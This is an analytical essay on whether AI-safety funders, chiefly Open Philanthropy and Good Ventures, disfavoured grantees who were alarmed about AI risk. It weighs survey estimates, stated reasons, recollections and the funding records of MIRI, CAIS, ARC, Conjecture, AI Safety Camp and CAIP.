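A few numerical estimates come from a May 2021 survey that Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, sent to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, 44 of whom replied. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports their answers to two questions. Respondents estimated how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended, and how likely the same loss was as a result of humanity doing too little technical safety research. Four respondents gave Open Philanthropy as their affiliation, and five gave MIRI. The table lists each group's answers, with respondents in the same order in both columns.

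| Affiliation | AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | Too little technical safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (4 people) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.35, 0.06 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.25, 0.05 |
| MIRI (5 people) | 0.98, 0.96, 0.70, 0.70, 0.66 | 0.96, 0.98, 0.80, 0.50, 0.26 |

Three of the four Open Philanthropy staff gave estimates far above 10% on the question about intentions, so Carlsmith's 5% seems unrepresentative of his colleagues' views. Shlegeris recalled thinking at the time that Carlsmith's low figure was silly, and he believed that most people who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants had higher estimates.

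But the question covers much more than extinction. A wonderful future that could have been far better would also count, so a 0.5 here isn't directly comparable to a 50% chance of "utter AI ruin". One of the staff who answered 0.5 included cases where human preferences are too incoherent for any outcome to be a clear success, but doubted that this was a central example. The other person who answered 0.5 had hardly thought about the numbers. The one who answered 0.35 had not worked on AI for about four years. The respondents also chose whether to reply, and four people are too few to represent a whole organization.

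The column on safety research probably matters more for grants. Respondents estimated, in effect, how much humanity would lose by not making an enormous effort on technical safety. No one at Open Philanthropy answered above 0.25, and no one at MIRI answered below 0.26. If these people were typical, Open Philanthropy's staff expected much less from additional technical research than MIRI's did, even when they thought the overall danger was considerable. A funder with that view would have less reason to pay for technical research by anyone, including optimists.

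In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. A commenter quoted this in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. Karnofsky agreed with another commenter's description of his views at the time, which took "takeover" to mean something truly catastrophic. By late 2025 he would have lowered the upper limit to perhaps 50%. These are limits on what he considered reasonable, so his own estimate could have been anywhere between them. Still, they show that the person in charge of AI risk grants was not firmly committed to a figure below 10%.

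Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants, has written that since 2010 his own reasoning has led him to think that everyone would probably die, or lose most of their power, if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions. He is more agnostic after considering other people's opinions, and his final estimate has not always been high enough for "probably". He thinks he and Yudkowsky differ mainly about how confident anyone can be about a technology nobody understands yet. Muehlhauser made grant recommendations, so he partly meets Yudkowsky's request for a pessimist with influence over money. However, his statement is a personal recollection and doesn't show which grants his view affected.

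### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He told Shlegeris that preparing for an earlier disaster was a good defense only if fewer people would have listened to MIRI without Open Philanthropy, and he doubted that. He thought that only ChatGPT had changed minds on a large scale, and that from then on Open Philanthropy's influence was "strongly net negative". Shlegeris asked whether this made his evidence about grants irrelevant. It largely did, because Yudkowsky was now arguing about Open Philanthropy's effect on public opinion, while Shlegeris had answered the question about money.

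Yudkowsky also wrote that when officials tell applicants that AI is probably far off and won't kill everyone, but that they will pay for some papers just in case, the result "tends to be papers that make net negative contributions". Shlegeris replied that this was a poor account of what the staff had thought. Another commenter asked why a funder's attitude should make an honest researcher's work harmful. Yudkowsky suspected that the cause was partly who got the grants and partly that researchers knew implicitly "where their bread is buttered", but he could not say how much each contributed.

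His example was superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, who he said had given AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He did not name a harmful safety paper. A commenter checked the apparent source, a 2022 forecasting tournament, and found that the superforecasters' figures implied a chance of at least 5%. Open Philanthropy has said it did not specifically fund that tournament, although it recommended $6.3 million for the organizers' later research.

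The forecasts also erred in the wrong direction for someone trying to please Open Philanthropy. The superforecasters expected the largest AI training runs of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra's report had predicted $1 billion runs in 2025. Yudkowsky suggested that the funder might secretly have wanted critics who were even less worried than it was, and he saw the same pattern in the prizes awarded in a 2023 essay contest. But he conceded that he should also give somewhat more weight to the simpler explanation, that the superforecasters had honestly made a terrible forecast.

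Cotton-Barratt saw the two reports as earnest attempts to work out the truth in public. Yudkowsky agreed that they were earnest, but he thought the staff had not understood how hard it is to keep one's beliefs from drifting toward what "plays well with our funders and friends". If he is right, Open Philanthropy's staff, who depended on a donor, faced pressure similar to the pressure on grantees to please Open Philanthropy. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that this pressure had changed a particular estimate.

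### Disagreement, deference and selection

A funder and its grantees can end up with similar estimates in several ways. They may have reached the same conclusion independently. Grantees may defer to the funder, either by changing their minds or by stating a number they don't believe. Or the funder may select people who already agree, perhaps without meaning to, because it likes the research that such people propose.

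Suppose ten researchers apply for grants. Five think the risk is 10%, five think it is 50%, and the funder's own estimate is 10%. If the funder supports only the first five, the average among grantees is 10% without anyone changing their mind. If it supports all ten, and the more worried five start saying 10% too, the average is again 10%. A survey of grantees would give the same result in both cases, even though the more worried researchers were denied grants in the first and misstated their beliefs in the second.

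A single match between a researcher's risk estimate and a funder's proves little. In August 2019, while Shah was at a center that Open Philanthropy funded, he guessed that there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people like him. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* records this figure as his view before he took other researchers' opinions into account. The remaining 10% matches the figure he later ascribed to Open Philanthropy. He seems unlikely to have been deferring to the funder, since he gave detailed reasons, held to a low estimate for years, and complained that the funder would not tell him its views. But his figure doesn't help to show whether Open Philanthropy was selecting people with views like his.

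Shah complained that staff kept their opinions from grantees. This practice can reduce deference, but it doesn't prevent selection, because a program officer who says nothing about the risk still ranks proposals by what they believe about it. It may make selection worse for applicants who disagree, since they can't argue against premises they haven't heard. The practice was far from universal. Open Philanthropy published Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports, and if Yudkowsky remembers correctly, its staff told MIRI which premises to address. Applicants who read the reports could guess fairly well what the funder believed.

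Shah accepted that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, but thought this was because they respected its thinking rather than because they wanted its money. He saw the same deference to Yudkowsky among rationalists, and thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred. If he is right, a funder's public estimate would move other people's estimates toward it even if the funder gave away no money.

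### From a funder's estimate to its treatment of applicants

A funder's low estimate of the risk does not necessarily hurt applicants who are more worried than the funder. In 2016, Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's unusual pessimism in MIRI's favor, although Open Philanthropy's staff did not share it.

A high risk estimate also doesn't guarantee that a funder will support an organization that shares it. Muehlhauser thinks people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should argue for this loudly and often. But he also believes that most concrete progress against the worst risks has come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. A grantmaker could share MIRI's fears and still prefer to fund people who work quietly, or worry about being associated with those who speak out. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy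 treated as senior advisers. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and not that it was dangerous. People with that fear might avoid an organization that publicly announces short timelines because they agree that timelines are short.

Of the statements in these sources, Karnofsky's 2022 range comes closest to a funder's stated dislike of high estimates, but he was objecting to confidence. An applicant at 60% fell well inside the range. Two of the five MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey gave answers that would have been outside it (0.96 and 0.98), although they were answering a different question. Karnofsky had equally little sympathy for people below 10%, which would have included anyone who still held the 5% estimate in Carlsmith's report, published by Karnofsky's own organization.

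## How far can funders' stated reasons be trusted?

In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser defended Open Philanthropy's AI grants, writing that a refusal "says nothing about why we declined to fund them" and that most outsiders' guesses were wrong. He was nearly right about refusals, because Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of the opportunities it came across. Even an applicant it had no objection to should have expected to be turned down.

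Suppose an ordinary funder refuses 95% of alarmed applicants, and a funder that penalizes alarm refuses 99%. Someone who initially considers the two equally likely should be only 51% sure of a penalty after seeing one refusal, but 17% sure after seeing one grant instead. A grant to an alarmed applicant is therefore much stronger evidence against a penalty than a refusal is for one. A non-renewal can be stronger evidence of a penalty than a refusal. If the ordinary funder drops 20% of its grantees and the penalizing one drops 60% of its alarmed grantees, a single non-renewal raises the probability of a penalty from 50% to 75%.

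Muehlhauser's statement also makes the funder's account hard to check. If outsiders can't infer the reason for a refusal from the refusal itself, they have only the funder's word for it, and he didn't say which guesses were wrong or what the true reasons were. Readers found problems where he was more specific. He posted a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticized AI companies, and a reader doubted that one of them, the publication Future Perfect, had received Open Philanthropy money. It hadn't, and he corrected the list. Another reader noticed that he mentioned recommending right-of-center policy work to "several funders" without naming Good Ventures. He confirmed only when asked that Good Ventures had ruled out some of that work.

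### What can distort a stated reason

MIRI's staff reviewed all four of Open Philanthropy's pages on its general support for MIRI before publication. A funder who knows that the grantee will read a draft may soften it or leave things out. Open Philanthropy explained in *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* that it sometimes wrote very little because a grantee was uncomfortable with what it wanted to share, and that it wanted to be able to do this without the short page looking unusual. A short page may therefore mean that the funder withheld a harsh opinion or that it had no strong opinion.

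Funders have even more room to be polite when they explain refusals. AI safety is a small field, and a grantmaker who tells an applicant that their research is weak may have to work with them next year. "We have other priorities this quarter" is easier to write and harder to argue with. Foundations may also worry about being sued if they accuse a named organization of misconduct.

Some funding decisions have no single reason behind them. The committee that set MIRI's 2019 and 2020 grants averaged its members' proposals, and each member may have had a different motive. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its teams.

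Even the reported size of a grant can differ between funders' records. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists the 2020 grant at $6,243,750, about a fifth less than Open Philanthropy reported, because it leaves out the share originally expected from Ben Delo.

Grantmakers may also be sincerely wrong about their own motives. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, 52 passersby were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

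The comparison is loose, because a grant investigation takes months and produces written arguments. But those arguments may not show why an applicant seemed promising or tiresome at the first meeting. A program officer could sincerely report doubts about someone's research when they were actually put off by hearing the applicant say for an hour that everyone will die.

### Public explanations have become shorter

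The four MIRI pages show the trend in miniature.

| Year | Grant | Approximate length of Open Philanthropy's page |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 26,900 characters |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 2,800 characters |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 1,100 characters |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 780 characters |

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI grew about fifteenfold, while the grant page shrank to about 3% of its former length. Some shortening was natural because later pages could refer to earlier ones. But by 2019, they were referring readers to opinions Open Philanthropy had published before MIRI began keeping most of its results private.

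Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth account of most grants. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that it no longer published one for every grant. He described a "rapidly growing gap" between the staff's reasons for their beliefs and the reasons they could share efficiently. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about AI risk, and they still gave only a broad outline of the case. He also worried that opponents would use published details to anticipate grantees' plans.

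Program officers used to write one document that both argued for a grant internally and explained it to the public. By 2016, other staff wrote a separate public version. This saved the program officers time, but outsiders no longer saw the document that had persuaded the decision-makers.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving said it had once published notes from nearly every conversation with experts and had written candidly about the possible downsides of new hires. It said this "radical transparency" had not scaled well as the organization grew.

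Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants*, examined the write-up of the largest grant in each of 30 areas as of February 2024. The grants averaged $14.2 million, and 23 of the write-ups had a main text of one paragraph. Data from a single date can't show a trend, but one paragraph is much shorter than the in-depth accounts that were normal before September 2016. Open Philanthropy still wrote more than some smaller funders. EA Funds usually gave one sentence, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave a few words.

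Someone who works at EA Funds replied that the number of grants was part of the explanation. The Long-Term Future Fund had written detailed reasoning for each grant when it made 27 in a round, but it was now making about 200 a year. Another commenter blamed how readers react, predicting that if Open Philanthropy published its internal analyses, someone would find mistakes in one, others would call the work irresponsible, and a further post would cite it as proof of incompetent leadership. Others pointed to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its full calculations, gets plenty of criticism for them, and is still widely trusted. The comparison isn't quite fair, since GiveWell exists to advise the public and Open Philanthropy's main audience was one couple.

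### When the donor's reasons differ from the adviser's

Open Philanthropy's staff could explain what they thought of a proposal, but the money belonged to Good Ventures. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It wrote that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It said its leaders were stretched too thin and wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to.

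The announcement did not list the areas. According to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, they included farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and funding for these had supported much of the recent work of the research group Rethink Priorities. They also included digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. In the forum discussion, one reader asked why such research would take more of the donors' attention than technical AI safety did.

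Dustin Moskovitz replied that he generally thought the dropped work was valuable, but he agreed that some of it burdened him, Tuna and the wider movement. He thought digital minds research encouraged the public to associate AI safety with films about conscious killer robots. He later withdrew part of this comment because readers kept misunderstanding it. He also objected that "PR risk" was too narrow a label, because energy, attention, capacity for stress and political influence were limited too. He did not want to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed, and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to defer to it by default.

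The announcement's explanation, "stretched too thin," was probably true but left out a lot. Moskovitz would not explain individual decisions, writing that he would "choose to be less legible instead," because critics used each explanation for further attacks.

Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that staff would now set a higher bar for grants that might take up the donors' limited attention. He accepted that staff could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants, but said that whether this share was "huge" was a matter of judgment. After this change, a refusal might mean that staff disliked the proposal, or that they liked it but expected the donors not to.

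In October 2025, Berger reported that Good Ventures was open to digital minds work again. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. He didn't think this made much practical difference, because other donors were already paying for some of the work. He didn't explain why Good Ventures had changed its mind. Coefficient Giving has since attracted more donors and accepts that their choices may differ from what its staff would consider ideal, so outsiders have more donors' reasons to work out.

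### How concern for reputation can penalize loud alarm

The best-known version of the reputation charge comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the rationalist forum LessWrong. In Aceso Under Glass' podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), he said that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. According to Habryka, a project had to be *obviously* low-risk because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

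In the comments on a repost of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one reader objected that "reputation" oversimplified Moskovitz's position and made him look bad. The reader thought Moskovitz also felt morally responsible for what his money supported, and found it draining to answer for projects he had no time to examine. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had complained about particular misreadings but confirmed the general picture. Moskovitz's own comments partly support both of them, since reputation was clearly one of his reasons but not the only one.

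A donor can penalize loud alarm to protect its reputation without having any opinion about whether the alarm is correct. Suppose a donor values three projects at 10 units each and funds any project worth at least 7 after subtracting the trouble it causes. A moderate group and a quiet pessimistic group cause no trouble, so both get grants. A third group is just as pessimistic but says so on television, and the donor subtracts 4 units for the angry emails and awkward meetings that follow. That leaves 6, so the group gets no grant, even if the donor privately agrees with everything it said.

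If the public later comes to share the group's fears, the trouble may fall to 1 unit and the group will get its grant, even though nobody has changed their mind about the research. A correct warning would therefore hurt an organization's chances of funding most while few people believed it. If Habryka is right about the lack of contact, the penalty can also fall on groups the donor wouldn't object to. Suppose the donor would object to two of ten outspoken groups. Staff who can't ask which two may avoid all ten.

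A grant can hurt a donor's reputation whatever the donor's own views, as Moskovitz found in San Francisco. Many residents resented him and Tuna for their perceived support of Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but in 2019 he and Tuna had funded unrelated work by a group that later backed Boudin. A public clarification helped only a little.

Karnofsky was already concerned about seeming alarmist before the period Habryka described. In 2016 he wrote that some people might see Open Philanthropy as "anti-technology and alarmist" for working on AI at all, though he thought it had largely managed this risk through careful public communication. An organization that wanted to avoid that label had some reason to keep its distance from grantees seen that way, but Open Philanthropy still made its largest grant to MIRI in 2020.

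Muehlhauser answered part of the charge in his post. He called Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible of the AI funders he advised. Several grantees regularly criticized leading AI companies, and he thought such criticism was too rare. Open Philanthropy had also helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors in a year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. These are good reasons to doubt that outspokenness alone disqualified anyone, but they don't show how Good Ventures treated groups that embarrassed it, which was closer to what its critics alleged.

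One commenter on the post said that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so a group that Good Ventures turned down would usually go unfunded. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, especially for his own team, and that right-of-center work was short of good projects rather than money.

### What makes a stated reason informative

A stated reason is informative if the funder would have been less likely to give it if it were false. "We have limited capacity" is very uninformative because a funder could write it to any applicant. A reason deserves more trust if it is specific enough for someone to show that it is wrong, if the funder stated it before the outcome, and if stating it was embarrassing or against the funder's interests. The best evidence is a later decision by the funder that the reason would have led people to expect.

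By these standards, Open Philanthropy's page on its 2016 grant to MIRI does well. Staff named the papers and described how they had judged them. Publicly criticizing an organization they had just decided to fund was also against their interest, because it invited the question of why they had funded it. MIRI's staff read the page before publication, but their review evidently didn't remove the main criticisms, which were harsh. The weakest part is the charge of unprofessional behavior, which came without examples.

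The page explains the 2016 grant, but it came after the decision. It is more useful as a forecast, because the staff said in advance that they would probably give more if a strong case for the research emerged, and probably stop after two or three years if none did. They also singled out the unpublished logical induction result, which they were unsure about until they could review it properly.

The next year Open Philanthropy raised MIRI's funding and cited an outside expert's praise for that same result. This suggests that its 2016 complaints about the research were not just an excuse. The reasons it gave in the two years don't fully match, though, because the praise was mainly evidence of technical merit, while the 2016 conditions for renewal stressed relevance.

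Open Philanthropy's 2017 explanation was fairly specific, and it was a little embarrassing to admit relying so heavily on one review. But the staff named neither the reviewer nor the adviser who vouched for the reviewer, so outsiders could check only the second reason, that Open Philanthropy had made several other AI grants in the meantime. MIRI's announcement is not a second source, because it quoted Open Philanthropy's explanation.

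The 2016 forecast was less accurate after the 2017 increase. Open Philanthropy's page on the 2019 grant mentions neither the reassessment that staff had planned to do after two years nor a stronger case for the research, yet the funder's yearly payments to MIRI grew. The reasons given in 2016 therefore predict the 2017 increase better than they predict the committee's two decisions, and they do little to explain why the grants stopped.

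### Recollection and hearsay

Private testimony can reveal what a funder would never publish, but it is usually weaker evidence than the funder's published reasons. Yudkowsky recalls that staff tied MIRI's chances to their own worldview. He is specific about what they said but not about who said it or when. He published this recollection years later to support an accusation, so he had little to lose by sharing it. An email from the time would be much stronger evidence.

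Habryka's account is stronger in some ways. He gave a rough date and described how the problem worked, and publicly criticizing the field's largest donor could be risky. But Open Philanthropy had already cut its funding for some of Lightcone's programs, so he had less to lose and a grievance. The best support for his claim is that Moskovitz admitted part of it when it would have been easier to say nothing.

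Recollections sometimes conflict. The commenter who argued with Muehlhauser about Good Ventures' share of the money said that staff had insisted until late 2023 that they would hardly ever reject a grant most of them considered much better than average. Muehlhauser replied that outsiders could never have assumed anything like this, because staff often disagreed and never decided by majority vote, but neither of them produced a document. Another critic, commenting on the podcast repost, had read through about four years of grants and concluded that almost all those likely to help with superintelligence dated from before Karnofsky left in April 2024. The critic gave no list or count that others could have checked against the public grants.

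Muehlhauser's admission about right-of-center policy work is more credible than any of these. It was awkward for his employer and fairly specific, although he called the boundaries fuzzy and wrote that they might shift. Less than a year later, Berger announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of such work, which makes sense only if it had previously been restricted.

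## What do comparisons with other grantees and other funders show?

If funders penalize alarm, an alarmed organization should get less money than a moderate one that is otherwise similar. The best evidence would be a comparison of applicants that are alike in every known respect except their risk estimates, but the AI safety field is too small to provide one. Some organizations do, however, share MIRI's alarm without its secrecy or its mathematical agenda, and their funding records help show whether alarm alone deters funders.

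The table covers seven organizations and lists MIRI twice because its work changed so much. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does research, trains newcomers and warns the public. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for ways to align AI with human interests, and Conjecture is a London company that works on AI safety. AI Safety Camp is a part-time online program for people new to the field. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress until 2025, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank. A cell is blank where the organizations' appeals and the funders' grant pages don't contain enough information to fill it.

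| Organization | Risk estimate | Openness | Agenda | Published work | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018–2020 | 66% to 98% (five staff, May 2021) | Most new results private | New foundations for AI | Few papers | $2.65 million (2019) and $7.70 million (2020) from Open Philanthropy |
| MIRI, since 2023 | No number, but its 2025 book treats extinction as the default | Public | Warnings and treaty proposals | Book, draft treaty, governance reports | $1.6 million match from SFF (2025); $10 million from Moskovitz (2026) |
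| CAIS | About 20% (2021); above 80% (2023) | Public | Machine learning research, training, advocacy | Benchmarks and methods | $12.5 million from Open Philanthropy (November 2022 to October 2023), then an exit |
| ARC | 20% or 46%, depending on the outcome (2023) | | Alignment techniques for machine learning | | $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy (November 2022) |
| Conjecture | Above 90% (undated) | | | | $245,000 from Open Philanthropy (April 2023), and other training grants |
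| AI Safety Camp | One organizer thinks alignment impossible, the other probably possible (January 2024) | Open applications | Varied projects by newcomers | Eight papers (by January 2024) | Refusal by the Long-Term Future Fund (about 2023); $200,000 from SFF (2025) |
| CAIP | | Public aims, some confidential results | Lobbying for mandatory audits | 14 research papers (by May 2025) | Eight refusals (by May 2025) |
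| IAPS | | | Policy research | | $11.5 million from Open Philanthropy (2025) |

The percentages don't all measure the same thing. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) explains that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then at 46%. He also gave a roughly even chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level, in a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2023). He could count as moderate or alarmed depending on which figure one picks.

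*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes Christiano's two figures and criticizes the habit of giving a single number. One person may give a high figure because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. A funder has good reason to treat them differently, since the second is more likely to propose something that money could still achieve.

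### Alarmed organizations that won grants

CAIS comes closest to combining alarm with conventional, published research. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, developed both methods that leading AI models use and influential benchmarks, which are the standard tests for comparing models. Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 program awarded him a 2023 fellowship, so Open Philanthropy was not alone in valuing his work. In 2023 he said his own risk estimate was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier.

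Open Philanthropy recommended $5.16 million for CAIS in November 2022, according to its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* describes another $1.43 million in February 2023 for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and competition prizes, and its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists $4.03 million more in April. CAIS therefore received about $10.6 million in six months, while MIRI's five grants, made between 2016 and 2020, came to $14.8 million.

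We would expect this if Open Philanthropy cared more about the type of research than about how alarmed the applicant was. But CAIS also brought new people into the field, which Open Philanthropy valued, and the two organizations got their grants years apart. Hendrycks's estimate is dated only to 2023, so the staff may have approved some or all of this money before they knew how worried he had become.

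Open Philanthropy then ended its support. Its *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* records a final $1.87 million, enough for about a year of operations, and gives no reason for the exit. In May, CAIS had published a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and by the end of the summer Hendrycks was safety adviser to xAI, which Elon Musk launched in July, as TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* recounts.

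Christiano and Christopher Olah, two of the four technical advisors who had helped Open Philanthropy judge MIRI in 2016, both signed the statement, so it can't have looked very extreme to people in Open Philanthropy's circle. That weakens any argument critics could make that the statement caused the exit. A foundation might also hesitate to support an organization whose director advises an AI company, or might decide that a suddenly famous group can raise money elsewhere. Hendrycks's high estimate, the statement and the xAI position all date from the same year, so we can't tell from the timing of the exit which of them mattered, if any did.

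ARC is a useful contrast with MIRI because it also worked on alignment under a leader, Paul Christiano, who was worried about the risk. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of a $1.25 million grant over two years, which followed earlier support in March 2022. The description stresses techniques that developers could adopt in existing machine learning systems. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had found that MIRI's agenda lacked this kind of relevance. Open Philanthropy also knew Christiano well by the time of the ARC grant because he had advised it, and an equally worried stranger with the same proposal might have done worse.

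Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, is more pessimistic than either of them. Sizzltek Wiki's table of public estimates lists his figure as above 90%, without a date. Open Philanthropy nevertheless recommended $245,000 to Conjecture in April 2023 for a London extension of MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Open Philanthropy says it also gave Conjecture $223,569 to host a machine learning engineering course, and according to Good Ventures, it later gave $223,134 for a four-week security bootcamp for twenty people.

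So a very high estimate of risk did not disqualify Conjecture from funding. But all three grants paid for teaching, and none paid for Conjecture's own research or Leahy's public warnings. A funder that disliked those warnings could still have considered Conjecture a convenient host for a course. The grants are good evidence against a blanket refusal to deal with pessimists, but weak evidence about whether pessimism affected funding decisions in subtler ways.

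### Less alarmed applicants who were turned down

If moderate organizations with strange agendas or thin output also lose their funding, MIRI's alarm about AI risk is less likely to explain its troubles. Such cases are hard to document, partly because moderate leaders seldom publish risk estimates and partly because nobody writes exposés about them. The nearest example is research on digital minds and invertebrate welfare, which Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024 because of limited attention and concern about the donors' reputation. The people doing this research had made no frightening claims about AI, so an unusual subject was evidently enough for them to lose funding.

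Two other applicants described the same lack of explanation that organizations alarmed about AI risk complain about. Apart Research, which runs AI safety research programs, said it had to appeal urgently for money partly because Open Philanthropy had engaged little with its grants. It had missed the chance to answer the funder's doubts. A senior director at the Brookings Institution, with more than fifteen years in public advocacy, negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks over an AI safety communications project and was then refused without a detailed explanation. Neither account mentions the applicant's own view of the risk. They show that unexplained refusals are ordinary, though either applicant could have been privately as worried as Leahy.

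### AI Safety Camp and the Long-Term Future Fund

AI Safety Camp lets little-known researchers propose projects and recruit newcomers to work on them. When it ran short of money, its organizers published an appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), and commenters argued about why funders had declined to fund the camp.

Oliver Habryka evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund and explained his decision publicly. He looked at the project leaders and their teams for what he thought was the 2023 edition. He was unexcited about almost all the research directions and thought the project leaders were markedly worse than in earlier years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few, so he recommended against a grant. These are objections to quality and relevance. Habryka is also unlikely to penalize applicants for alarm about AI risk, since he has complained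 that concern for reputation made Open Philanthropy too timid.

Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, replied that critics were judging it by the wrong standard. MATS picks the strongest applicants and gives them well-known mentors, but many more people are worth helping than it has room for. She accepted any project whose leader had thought about AI risk and could explain how the plan might reduce it. She thought the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet, and that picking only the strongest applicants would probably miss it.

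A former participant guessed that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS, in which case it would need only 2% of MATS's impact to be equally good value. Another, who had given €5,000, wrote that four of the six people on his research team at Apollo had attended a camp. After a very brief look at the newest projects, he didn't think they were worse on average than those from his own year. Habryka and the camp's defenders could therefore agree that most of the projects were weak and still disagree about the grant, because he was judging the research while they were judging how many people the camp helped start careers in the field.

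They also disagreed about the publication record. In his comment *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (25 January 2024), Thomas Kwa found that only two of the papers the organizers listed were from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop. A defender answered that the list contained only eight papers since the first camp in 2018. That makes about one paper a year recently, compared with one and a half before, and with numbers this small the drop could easily be chance. The other organizer, Remmelt Ellen, pointed to about fifty research outputs of all kinds and said the camp had never tried to maximize papers.

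Ellen and Linsefors had split the camp into two streams. Ellen believed that nobody can make general AI safe, and he accepted only projects that aimed to stop AI progress. Linsefors thought alignment was probably possible, and her stream had most of the projects. If funders had objected only to Ellen's pessimism, they could have offered to pay for Linsefors's stream, much as Habryka considered paying for individual teams.

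Kwa complained that Ellen kept sharing essays arguing that advanced AI is uncontrollable. Christiano had written that the whole scientific community would probably consider this writing "crankery". Ellen called that somewhat hyperbolic and said critics should examine the argument, though he accepted that he had shared some of the posts before they were ready. The complaint was about bad reasoning, but the essays' conclusion was extremely pessimistic, and readers may be quicker to find fault with an argument when they reject its conclusion. Christiano's own estimates make it hard to argue that he objected simply because the conclusion was pessimistic.

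The camp survived the refusal but was hurt by it. The organizers earned nothing for running an edition with 150 participants, according to their next appeal, *Funding Case* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024). By December 2024 they were offering donors several options, including $15,000 to support ten projects without a full program and $300,000 to cover stipends for forty. The camp's format had also changed to rely less on established mentors in the same years that Ellen's beliefs changed, so a funder who liked the early camps and refused the later ones might have been reacting to either change.

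### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP was a lobbying group that wanted Congress to require outside audits of the most advanced AI systems. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for money because the group had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month. He wrote that donors had made six-figure gifts in 2024 after a half-hour video call. In 2025 he had asked Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the writer Scott Alexander, the donor JueYan Zhang and MIRI, and all eight had turned him down. CAIP closed soon afterward.

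MIRI's presence on the list counts against the idea that funders turned CAIP down for being too alarmed, because MIRI is more pessimistic than CAIP ever was in public. CAIP did not call for a pause in AI development because its lobbyists had found that the idea drew blank stares and quickly ended meetings. MIRI thought extinction was extremely likely without an international effort to suspend frontier AI research. It may have refused because CAIP's policy demands were too modest, or because it isn't mainly a grantmaker and needed its own money.

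Green-Lowe later published several of the refusals and described his conversations with funders. Their objections were of different kinds.

| Type of objection | What funders told CAIP |
|---|---|
| Quality | Open Philanthropy doubted its "political aptitudes" and its lobbying record |
| Advocacy as an activity | Open Philanthropy set an especially high bar for lobbying groups; some funders no longer thought politics was an effective route to AI safety |
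| Message | A Long-Term Future Fund manager thought it blurred extinction with more ordinary AI failures |
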